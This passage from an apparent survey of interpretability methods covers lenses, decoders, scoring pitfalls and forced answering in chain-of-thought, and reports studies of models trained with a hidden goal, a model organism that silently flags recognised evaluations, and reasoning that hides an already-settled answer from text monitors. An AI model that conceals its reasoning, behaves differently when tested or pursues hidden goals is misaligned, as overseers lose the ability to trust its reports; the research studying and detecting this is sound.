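Natural language autoencoders have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to audit a model trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's hidden states sometimes named the study, even for general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" But the verbalizer, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents. Autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the verbalizer's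 knowledge alone was not enough to produce such references. A more direct test would use the original verbalizer to describe states from a model that had never seen the documents.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that descriptions can add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or a book's historical period. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than with the text itself. It is still unclear whether the states already represented these traits or the verbalizer inferred them from other clues in the states.

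### Controls for a decoder

A simple control is to run the target prompt without a useful state. For the Diana example, a researcher could leave the "x" in place or insert the average of many states. If the model still writes about British royalty, the prompt is causing it. A researcher could also insert a random vector of the same length, but it is so unlike a normal state that nonsense output would prove little.

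Inserting a state from another prompt tests whether the reading depends on the particular state inserted. A state from "Catherine, Princess of Wales" should not give Diana. The test can show more when the two prompts are similar. Gong and colleagues swap states in a similar way for their Concept Lens. They keep the list of candidate phrases fixed, so any change in the ranking must come from the state. Such swaps can't show that a description is fully accurate, because Denamganaï's results show that it can match the right state every time and still be wrong in its details.

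Trying several target prompts helps show whether an answer came from the wording of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders to answer questions about hidden states and found that simple rewording shifted the decoders' scores by up to 10 per cent. A question can also suggest its own answer, so a plausible answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" is weaker evidence than a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

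Goswami and Bompilwar note in *Lenses* (2024) that when a Patchscopes reading makes no sense, the source model, the target model or the prompt could be the cause. They suggest trying several target models. This would help to find a faulty one, but if all of them can produce Diana's dates without the hidden state, their agreement does not show that the state contained those dates.

To test whether a hidden state contains a fact, we need a decoder that doesn't already know it. If the decoder can still report the fact, the fact probably came from the state. A failure is less informative, because a decoder may need some knowledge of a subject to put it into words.

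### Huginn-3.5B: two decoders, opposite readings

In some models, the final layers can decode the hidden states. Huginn-3.5B passes its input through two transformer layers, runs four more in a loop, and then applies two final layers, called the coda, before the output step. Running the loop more times gives the model more computation per token without adding parameters. If the model uses the loop to reason in steps, its hidden states might show an intermediate result before the answer.

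Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). They used 2,000 arithmetic questions, each with three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" They used instructions and four worked examples to get Huginn to give only the answer. With 16 passes through the loop, Huginn answered 19 per cent correctly.

They read the state at the last token after each block in two ways, with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which first sends the state $s$ through the two closing blocks, $C$:

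$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big)$$

On the first 100 questions, the two readings were nearly opposite. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens from blocks 1 to 3 were numbers or minus signs, but almost none from block 4 were. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens from block 4 were numeric, but almost none from blocks 1 and 2 were. In one example, the logit lens gave "unity" and "friendships" at block 4, while the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "1" for the same state. At block 1, the logit lens gave "5", "3" and "1", and the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification".

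The coda decodes block 4's states well and others badly, which is unsurprising because it normally receives states only from block 4. A researcher with only the logit lens might have concluded that the model loses its numbers at block 4 and recovers them on the next pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that block 4 differs because its output goes both to the next pass and to the coda. The coda's reading of block 4 is close to what the model would answer if the loop stopped there, but the coda's two full layers may do some of the arithmetic themselves.

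The researchers looked for intermediate results in the 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. They tracked the ranks of both digits over the 16 passes, using the logit lens at block 3 and the coda lens at block 4, and tracked the word "the" for comparison. If the model worked in steps, they expected the intermediate digit to rise towards rank 1 before the final digit did.

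The intermediate result and the final digit both rose quickly in rank in the first few passes, with the final digit generally higher. Around the sixth pass, the order reversed for most questions. The researchers suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer using the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

Extra passes did little for harder problems either. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.11 per cent with 4 passes to 4.93 per cent with 32, and did not improve beyond that. With written reasoning and 64 passes, accuracy was 24.87 per cent under strict scoring. The model could still be doing some hidden reasoning in the loop, but any such reasoning is a poor substitute for written steps.

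The rank curves can't rule out that the model computes 6 before 7. Each pass runs four blocks, so the model could compute both numbers in order within a single pass, and a reading taken once per pass would show them at the same time. The model could also hold the 6 at an earlier token position, such as the "3" in the question, while the researchers read only the last one. Or it could represent the 6 in a form that neither lens decodes. This is a real possibility because the choice of lens determines whether this model's states appear to contain numbers at all.

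The curves are also weak evidence in the other direction. Once the model represents that the answer will be a digit, all ten digits should rise above "the", whether or not it has computed any of them. A digit that plays no part in the question would have been a better comparison than "the". Lu and colleagues say their results do not rule out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for these lenses to detect, and they suggest trying activation patching next.

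## How word lists, token frequency and scoring rules change a reading

In the Huginn experiment, all ten digits could rise above "the" as soon as the model represented that some digit was coming. Other lenses have the same problem, because a claim such as "this layer represents 6" depends on the lens, which tokens the researcher looks up, and what they compare the scores with. Mistakes in choosing the tokens or the comparison can produce a false result even when the lens works well.

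### Tokens that score high whatever the state

Some tokens get high scores from almost any hidden state. To see why, split the normalised state $x$ into its average over many texts, $\mu$, and the remainder. If $w_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding, its score is

$$z_t = w_t\cdot\mu + w_t\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every text, so it acts as a fixed prior for the token. In GPT-2, part of this prior comes from the learned shift in the final normalisation. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) multiplies this shift by each token's row and notes that tokens with more negative results tend to have lower probabilities.

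The second term changes with the text, and changes more for tokens with longer rows. Such a token gets both very high and very low scores, but only the high ones put it at the top of a list. Suppose two tokens' scores each follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second. The first token scores above 4 about 0.003 per cent of the time, and the second about 2.3 per cent.

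Models differ in which tokens have long rows. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a study of models that answer in the wrong language, found that the longest 5 per cent of rows belonged mostly to tokens in Latin script, Chinese or Japanese. In GPT-2, by contrast, tokens with lower probabilities tend to have longer rows.

An image-reading test in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows how a prior can be mistaken for a discovery. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained a small adapter to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers. The model receives a picture as a series of vectors, one for each small patch. For each patch and layer, the researchers checked which of two words scored higher.

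When the logit lens gives different words at different layers, the change may not show a language model gradually working out what it is seeing. On pictures of dogs on grass, the lens gave "grass" everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to win on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. On six pictures of cats with no dog in them, "dog" beat "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45. Both early results would appear without any information from the picture if "grass" started with the highest score, followed by "dog" and then "cat".

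Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often "dog" won on the patches of six dogs, minus how often it won on the patches of six cats. A lens that always gives "dog" scores zero. The logit lens scored poorly before about layer 50, falling to zero near layer 25 and at layers 41 to 43. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer onward.

Twelve pictures is a small sample, but a linear probe also separated objects from their background in the adapter's output, before the language model had processed it. The probe scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing, and the model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. The late appearance of "dog" therefore reflects the logit lens more than when the information arrived. But in three smaller Qwen3 models connected to the same encoder, the logit lens distinguished the animals better than the Jacobian lens did in the late layers.

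### One concept, many tokens

Even a simple word can have several entries in the vocabulary, each with its own score. For example, there may be separate entries for "evaluation" with a leading space, without one, and with a capital letter. Longer words such as "photosynthesis" may have no entry of their own.

Tokenization affects some scripts more than others. To illustrate the logit lens, *The Latin Substrate* uses the older Llama-2-13B because its vocabulary has single tokens for characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Llama 3 splits these characters into bytes, so the lens shows fragments that are hard to read. Someone comparing the two models could mistake this difference in tokenization for a difference in what the models represent.

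Researchers often avoid the problem of words that split into several tokens by testing only single-token words. Wendler and colleagues did this for Chinese and English, which left them with 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns. This makes the readings easier to interpret, but they may not hold for rarer or more abstract concepts.

Synonyms split a concept's probability. If a lens gives "small" 0.3, "big" 0.2 and "large" 0.2, the top token is "small", although "big" and "large" together have 0.4. Adding the probabilities of synonyms fixes this example but favours whichever concept has the longer word list.

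A single token can also have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" with Qwen3.5-2B. The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The researchers split this difference into contributions from features shared by many rows of the unembedding, and the largest contributions came from features related to software defects. A researcher counting animal words would have wrongly included "bug".

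Automatic matching causes further errors, because a search for "fish" inside longer tokens also finds "selfish". A word list can miss words in other languages. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) searched the top 100 tokens for words related to a model's hidden behaviour. Its search included Chinese, Japanese and German translations because those languages were common among the top tokens.

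In one setting, the behaviour concerned poison and fish, and the search found no words related to either in a vector computed from neutral text. To check that the method could find such words, the researchers applied the same lens and word list to a vector that had to contain information about the behaviour, and found ten matches. This makes the earlier lack of matches more informative, though not conclusive.

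### Two word lists for evaluation awareness

Word lists matter most when researchers look for something vague, such as whether a model has recognised that someone is testing it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tested whether the Jacobian lens could predict the sign from hidden states recorded before the model wrote it.

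They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. If two runs with the sign score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1, the run with the sign scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the readout tends to give higher scores to runs without the sign.

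The first word list followed Anthropic's earlier work and had only two words for evaluation, "fictional" and "simulation". A much longer list included words such as "test", "benchmark" and "graded", and the score subtracted words for ordinary use such as "customer" and "production". The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531 for the two-word list and 0.717 for the longer one, using the same lens and states from just before the model began its reasoning.

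| Prompts | Two-word list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts with varied test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (hypothetical scenarios) | 0.446 | 0.516 |

One likely reason is that the lists capture different suspicions. "Fictional" and "simulation" fit a model that suspects an invented scenario, while "test" and "graded" fit one that recognises an exam question. The trained model mostly recognised exam questions. It used the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

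Selection may also explain part of the gap. The longer list's result was the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens, at the best of 11 positions in the run. If 22 independent scores with no predictive value had AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5, the best would average about 0.60. The 22 scores overlap, so the effect should be smaller, but choosing the best position increases it. Halfway through the model's reasoning, the longer list's AUCs were all between 0.47 and 0.54.

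Donnelly and colleagues avoided one form of selection by taking the range of layers from earlier work before seeing their own results. For their linear probes, they had to choose a layer separately at each position, and they put 12 neutral directions through the same procedure. At the position where the best real probe reached a median AUC of 0.661, the 95th percentile for the neutral directions was 0.692. An equivalent test for the lens would be to score many unrelated word lists of the same size and report the best score.

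A high AUC can also come from something unrelated to evaluation. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the prompt, when the model had processed only one word of the question, the longer list had an AUC of 0.975 and the two-word list 0.022. Both lists separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but in opposite directions.

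### Ranks, probabilities and dropped options

Scoring by rank, probability or top-k membership can lead to different readings of the same change. Suppose "Mars" ranks first at layer 10 with a probability of 0.0005, and third at layer 20 with a probability of 0.1. Its rank has worsened, its probability has risen 200-fold, and it counts as a top-10 word at both layers.

A token's rank is least informative where the distribution is nearly flat, and even ranking first may mean very little there. Wendler and colleagues found an entropy of about 14 bits in the first half of Llama-2's layers, roughly the same as if the probability were spread evenly over 16,000 tokens.

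Researchers often compare only a few possible answers. Suppose a lens gives "Yes" a probability of 0.009 and "No" a probability of 0.001. Dropping the other 99 per cent and rescaling the rest to add up to one gives

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009+0.001}=0.9,\qquad \frac{0.001}{0.009+0.001}=0.1$$

Rescaling the probabilities of the two answers to total 100 per cent makes the state appear to support "Yes" with 90 per cent confidence, although the full reading gave "Yes" less than 1 per cent. If a later layer gives the two answers 45 and 5 per cent, the rescaled reading is still 90 and 10 per cent, so it doesn't show that both probabilities rose fiftyfold.

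The rescaled numbers depend only on the difference between the two logits, so they measure the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" but not whether it is about to give either answer. They also include any difference in the two words' priors. If "Yes" has a fixed lead of 2.2 logits, a state with no information about the question will read as 90 per cent "Yes". Researchers can guard against the first error by reporting the total probability of the listed answers, and against the second by reversing the question so that the right answer changes.

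Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, compared full and rescaled confidence by asking three models whether news articles were real or fake. They labelled the answers A and B, varying which meant "real" so that a general preference for "A" would not favour one verdict, and applied the logit lens at each layer. They then repeated the test with real articles rewritten to sound like tabloids and fake ones rewritten to sound like reputable newspapers.

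Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. At the final layer, the rewriting's large effects on this error were nearly the same whether confidence was computed over the full vocabulary or over only the two answer options. For LLaMA-3-8B on one set of articles, the rewriting raised the error by 0.319 with full-vocabulary confidence and by 0.332 with two-option confidence. Across all models and datasets, the two measures differed by at most about 0.05 on these large effects.

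Small effects were less stable. When an objective or neutral rewrite replaced the original article, the same model's error fell by 0.016 on the full-vocabulary measure but rose by 0.007 on the two-option measure. Singh and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the direction of this change.

The agreement at the final layer does not hold in the middle layers, where the top token is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. Full-vocabulary accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of the 32-layer models. When scoring compares only the two answer letters, a state that contained nothing about the article would still score about 50 per cent, because one of the letters must be chosen.

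This also matters for the study's claim that the models briefly become overconfident and then correct themselves in the last layers. Full-vocabulary scoring counts a confident prediction of an ordinary word as a confident wrong verdict, so some of the early error may be unrelated to judging the news. Comparing the two measures at every layer would show how much of the error this explains.

### Averages over different kinds of token

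Researchers often average results over every token a model has to predict, and the mix of tokens can then make layers appear to differ. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*. They moved the outputs of either the first or the last third of a model's layers 20 per cent of the way towards an average, without using a lens, and measured the drop in accuracy, $D$, at predicting the token three places ahead.

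They compared worked solutions to maths problems with text from Wikipedia:

$$\big[D_{\text{early}}(\text{maths})-D_{\text{early}}(\text{Wikipedia})\big]-\big[D_{\text{late}}(\text{maths})-D_{\text{late}}(\text{Wikipedia})\big]$$

A positive result seems to show that early layers are especially important for mathematics. The result was positive in all five models tested, including Qwen2.5-7B (+0.025).

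In the Qwen result, whitespace targets had a value of +0.518, while words, numbers and punctuation all had negative values. Leaving out whitespace changed the overall result from +0.025 to −0.025, and it also reversed the sign in the Llama and Gemma models examined this way. Whitespace made up only 8.1 per cent of Qwen's targets in the maths text and 2.5 per cent in the Wikipedia text.

Disturbing the late layers made the three models predict a single space at 70 to 91 per cent of positions in the maths text, whatever the right token was. Their accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2 per cent to between 79 and 95 per cent as a result. This rise counted as negative damage, and subtracting it increased the overall result. Repeating the test on more models did not reveal the problem because the texts always contained a similar mixture of tokens.

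The mix of tokens in a text can also affect a plot of a lens's accuracy by layer. If spaces and commas become readable at earlier layers than names, the model will appear to reach its predictions earlier in a text with more punctuation than in one with less, even if it handles each type of token the same way in both. Reporting each type separately, or giving both texts the same mix of types, removes this difference.

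### Do multilingual models pass through English?

Most of these problems arise in a dispute about whether models use English internally when working in other languages. It began with the experiment by Wendler and colleagues in which Llama-2 translated "fleur" into Chinese and the logit lens gave "flower" in the middle layers. About 90 per cent of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13 per cent was Chinese.

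The three tasks were translating a word into Chinese, filling a gap in a Chinese sentence, and repeating a Chinese word. In the first two, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell again, and that of the Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the repetition task, the two probabilities rose together from the start.

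Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that is not tied to any language but is closer to English words than to words in other languages. The lens would then give "flower" because that is the nearest word, not because the model translates into English and back.

Later studies found that the pattern varies with the model's training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on translation between 13 languages, adding up the probabilities of synonyms. In English-to-Chinese translation, Llama 3.1 gave mostly English until the last layers. Aya-23, which has more balanced training data, showed several languages in layers 20 to 27, with English still the highest. Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama-2 model trained further on Chinese, gave mostly Chinese.

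The example has a weakness: English was also the language of the word to be translated, so the lens may simply have shown the input. Trinley and colleagues also ignored probabilities below 0.1 to avoid false matches, but a cut-off like this can make a mixed reading look like a single language. If English had 0.12 and five other languages had 0.08 each, only English would remain, even though it had less than a quarter of the six languages' combined probability.

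Aya-23's readings included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and although the dataset was designed to limit overlap between languages, some may remain. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, could not tell Chinese and Japanese apart by token, so it reported only "English" and "non-English". It treats its logit-lens results as suggestive, not as evidence of cause.

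A reading in Latin letters is not necessarily English. *The Latin Substrate* had Llama-2-13B rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. Before the Devanagari characters appeared, the lens gave "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word, "kaduva", in Latin letters. A researcher who classified tokens by script alone would have counted these as evidence for English.

The main objection is that English tokens could win because their scores are larger or more variable. Such a bias could explain why the concept appears as "flower" rather than its Chinese equivalent, but not why the lens gives "flower" rather than "book", so the state must contain something about the concept. *Language Confusion Gate* found that Chinese and English tokens both had long rows in the unembedding matrices of the models it studied, so row length alone may not explain the preference for English. Dividing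 each score by the length of the token's row would test this directly in Llama-2.

The language of the texts used to fit a lens can bias its readings. He and colleagues built Jacobian lenses from 100 English or 100 Chinese texts and applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. For 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens.

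In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer, while lenses built from different texts in the same language differed on only 1 to 10 per cent. The language of a Jacobian lens's top word is therefore poor evidence about the language the model is computing in. The original Llama-2 result isn't affected by this, because it used the logit lens, which isn't fitted on any text. When the lenses' top words differed, the same feature of the unembedding contributed most to both scores in 44 per cent of cases in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral. This fits the idea of a shared concept that can appear as a word in either language.

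Changing the states gives better evidence, because the result does not depend on a lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma-3-4b translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In six pairs of directions, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language.

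Copying the state at layer 15 brought the output 8.0 points closer to the correct English translation on chrF++, a measure based mainly on matching character sequences. At layer 16 the gain was 28.5 points. But a state from a different sentence gave almost identical gains of 7.8 and 28.5, so at these layers the copied state led the model to use English but did not supply the sentence's content. The matching sentence did better only at layer 17, with a gain of 36.1 points against 31.8.

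Content became available at the same layer in a multiple-choice reading test. Copying the state from a correct run of the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Copying a state from another question never gave much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The choice between languages other than English was settled only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model, and conclude that models start from an English default before content becomes available.

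If so, the preference for English isn't just an error of the lens, because copying the state changed what the model wrote. But in the English comparison, the donor prompts instructed the model to translate into English. The comparison therefore shows where the model holds an instruction to use English, but doesn't by itself show that the model passes through English on the way to Chinese.

To measure how far token priors explain the lens results, researchers could record each token's score on many unrelated prompts at the same layer and then standardise it:

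$$\tilde z_t=\frac{z_t-m_t}{s_t}$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score on those prompts. Suppose "flower" scores 8, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, while the Chinese word scores 5, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standardised scores are then 1 for "flower" and 4 for the Chinese word. If English still led after this correction, larger or more variable scores could not fully explain its lead. If the lead vanished, the result would be ambiguous, because subtracting the mean would also remove a real English default present in every state.

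Comparing models trained mainly on different languages gives limited evidence about whether English is a necessary step, because the training also changes the unembedding, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 has about 20,000 extra tokens. A more direct test would remove whatever distinguishes "flower" from its Chinese equivalent in the middle layers, while keeping the concept they share. If the model still wrote the correct Chinese word, it would not have needed the English one.

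## Forcing an answer partway through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can cut the text short and make the model answer immediately. This method, called forced answering, goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which used it to test whether models depend on the reasoning they write. If a model gives the same answer after three sentences of reasoning as after thirty, it may not have needed the rest.

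The model first reasons and answers as usual. The researcher splits the reasoning into steps $c_1,\dots,c_T$, keeps the first $t$, marks the reasoning as finished and appends a request for the answer, $S$. The model then continues from

$$X_t=(q,\,c_1,\dots,c_t,\,S)$$

where $q$ is the question, and the researcher records its answer $a_t$ or the probabilities of the possible answers. Repeating this for every $t$ from 0 (no reasoning at all) to $T$ gives a series of forced answers to compare with the final one.

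Studies differ in where they cut off the reasoning and how they prompt for an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut at paragraph breaks and open an answer field in which the next token should be a letter from A to D. They rescale the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one, which hides how likely the model was to write any of them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut after each sentence and start a new one for the model to finish with its final answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tell the model to stop reasoning and let it write up to 64 tokens. Researchers can also score a fixed answer token by token, as some studies of latent reasoning do.

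### Deciding when a model has committed

Suppose a model reasons in six steps and ends with the answer A, and its forced answers after each step are B, A, A, C, A, A. Under a first-hit rule, the model commits at the first step where the forced answer equals the final one, which is step 2. Under a stable rule, it commits at the first step from which all forced answers equal the final one, which is step 5:

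$$t_{\text{first}}=\min\{t: a_t=a_T\},\qquad t_{\text{stable}}=\min\{t: a_s=a_T\ \text{for all}\ s\ge t\}$$

Four of the six steps come after the commitment under the first rule, but only one does under the second. The stable rule is closer to the idea of a point after which the answer no longer changes. But it describes a single run, and the model might still have ended on C if it had continued differently from step 5.

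Scalena and colleagues use a third rule, which picks the step with the largest rise in confidence, $p_t-p_{t-1}$. If the model's confidence is 0.35 before any reasoning and then 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95, the rule picks step 6. The paper's main text defines confidence as the probability of the most likely next token, while an appendix defines it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest rise could occur when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. But in one test on competition mathematics, the forced answer at the chosen step matched the final answer in every run they had kept.

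Parekh and Goyal use the first-hit rule but compare the forced answers with the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer. If $c$ is the first step at which the forced answer is correct, they count every later step as "performative", and the performative share of the reasoning is

$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

If A is correct in the six-step example, the share is 4/5, whereas the stable rule would give 1/5. If C is correct, the rule places the commitment at step 4, even though the model later answers A. If no forced answer is correct, the share is zero by convention.

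They argue that this rule allows for self-correction. In one of their examples, the model corrects 1,200 to 200, and the rule places the commitment at the correction. That works when a model moves from a wrong answer to the right one. But in the six-step example, the model moves from A to C and back to A, and the rule counts the steps that brought it back as redundant.

### Answers that are available early

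Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). One was a probe that predicted the answer from a weighted mixture of the hidden states at all tokens so far. The other was a text monitor, a second language model that read the partial reasoning and named the answer it pointed to. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to give no answer if the text did not yet favour one.

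On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of two methods rises over the course of the reasoning, where zero means that they rise together. For forced answers and the monitor, the difference with DeepSeek-R1 was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS it was 0.334 and 0.185, a much weaker contrast between the two sets.

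The researchers call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of. The gap they report between the model and the monitor is partly built into the comparison, because the monitor can't identify the answer until the text favors one, while the model may be able to answer from the question alone. The results show that the answer was available before the text revealed it, but not that the model had stopped considering other answers.

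The probe results also show that the final answer is easier to read from many tokens together than from one. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe that combined many tokens was right 88.0 per cent of the time, averaged over positions, while a linear probe on one token's state was right 31.9 per cent of the time. A many-token probe trained on random labels scored 28.2 per cent. Forced answering has a similar advantage over single-state readouts, because the model can attend to everything written so far.

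On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens when it was stopped once the probe was 95 per cent confident. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping it at 80 per cent confidence also kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and halved the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, of up to 80 and 30 per cent respectively.

Scalena and colleagues looked for the point where gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B settle on an answer, using two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma's jump often came after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43 to 68 per cent. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the jump as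 before it, so these words are a poor sign that a model is still deciding.

Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which the model answered wrongly without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This filter removes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning, and it favours runs with a large rise somewhere. It may also help explain why Boppana and colleagues emphasise task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family has a stronger effect.

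To test whether the later steps matter, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the text, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they instead altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95 per cent. With 50 per cent of the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27 per cent of runs in the first condition and 72 per cent in the second. The earlier text matters more, but altering only the later numbers also leaves the model a clean copy of the working that led to the answer. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the later steps have "little to no influence".

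They also trained probes to detect the jump, so that a model could stop there. The largest typical saving was 55 per cent of the reasoning, for Gemma on mathematics and Qwen on one of the other sets. But the Gemma probe fired too early in 16 per cent of the mathematics runs and never fired in 25 per cent. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, stopping at the first signal saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent.

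Parekh and Goyal used forced answers to change how models reason. They labelled every step after the first correct forced answer as performative, trained a probe to recognise such steps, and gave no reward in training to reasoning that the probe scored too highly. On programming problems, the share of answers that the probe flagged fell from 26.7 to 7.6 per cent. A separate language model that did not see the probe's scores judged 73 per cent of the reasoning faithful, up from 49 per cent. At the end of training, the model solved 18.3 per cent of 131 problems, compared with 21.4 per cent without this filter. On school mathematics, the reported reduction of about 100 per cent was a fall from three flagged answers out of 500 to none.

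On MMLU-Redux, the probe flagged only 1.6 per cent of answers even without the filter, although Boppana and colleagues found a lot of performative reasoning on the same questions. The two results are not comparable, because Parekh and Goyal tested a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, and report how often a probe score exceeds 0.9, not how early the forced answer is right. Their labels also count no steps as performative if the reasoning never yields a correct forced answer, and this model answered 38 per cent of the questions wrongly.

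In one forecasting study, the model's answer was often available before any reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B news articles and questions about future events, then supplied an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4 per cent of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72 per cent.

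A match of 67 per cent may be higher than it looks, because the model's usual answers also vary. In a smaller version of the forecaster, even at the lowest randomness setting, only 66 per cent of the runs on a question gave the most common answer. The articles probably raise the match too, because a model that can find a likely answer in them has little to work out in writing. The smaller model was right on 86 to 94 per cent of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26 to 33 per cent when they did not.

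### Why one study finds almost no early answers

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, reports a result that seems to contradict these results. Garcia had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K and forced an answer after each step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full reasoning |
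|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |

Accuracy after step 1 was 3.5 per cent of accuracy after full reasoning for the smaller model and 4.1 per cent for the larger one. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers the models eventually got right were therefore available after the first step. Garcia concludes that the models work towards the answer as they write.

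Much of the contradiction comes from the definition of an early answer. Garcia's figure covers only one fixed point near the start, so a model that settled on its answer at step 2 of 10 would count as having no early answer, even though 80 per cent of its reasoning remained. After three steps, the 3B model already gave correct answers about half as often as after its full reasoning. This is compatible with Gemma reaching its answer a fifth of the way through, or gpt-oss-20b halfway.

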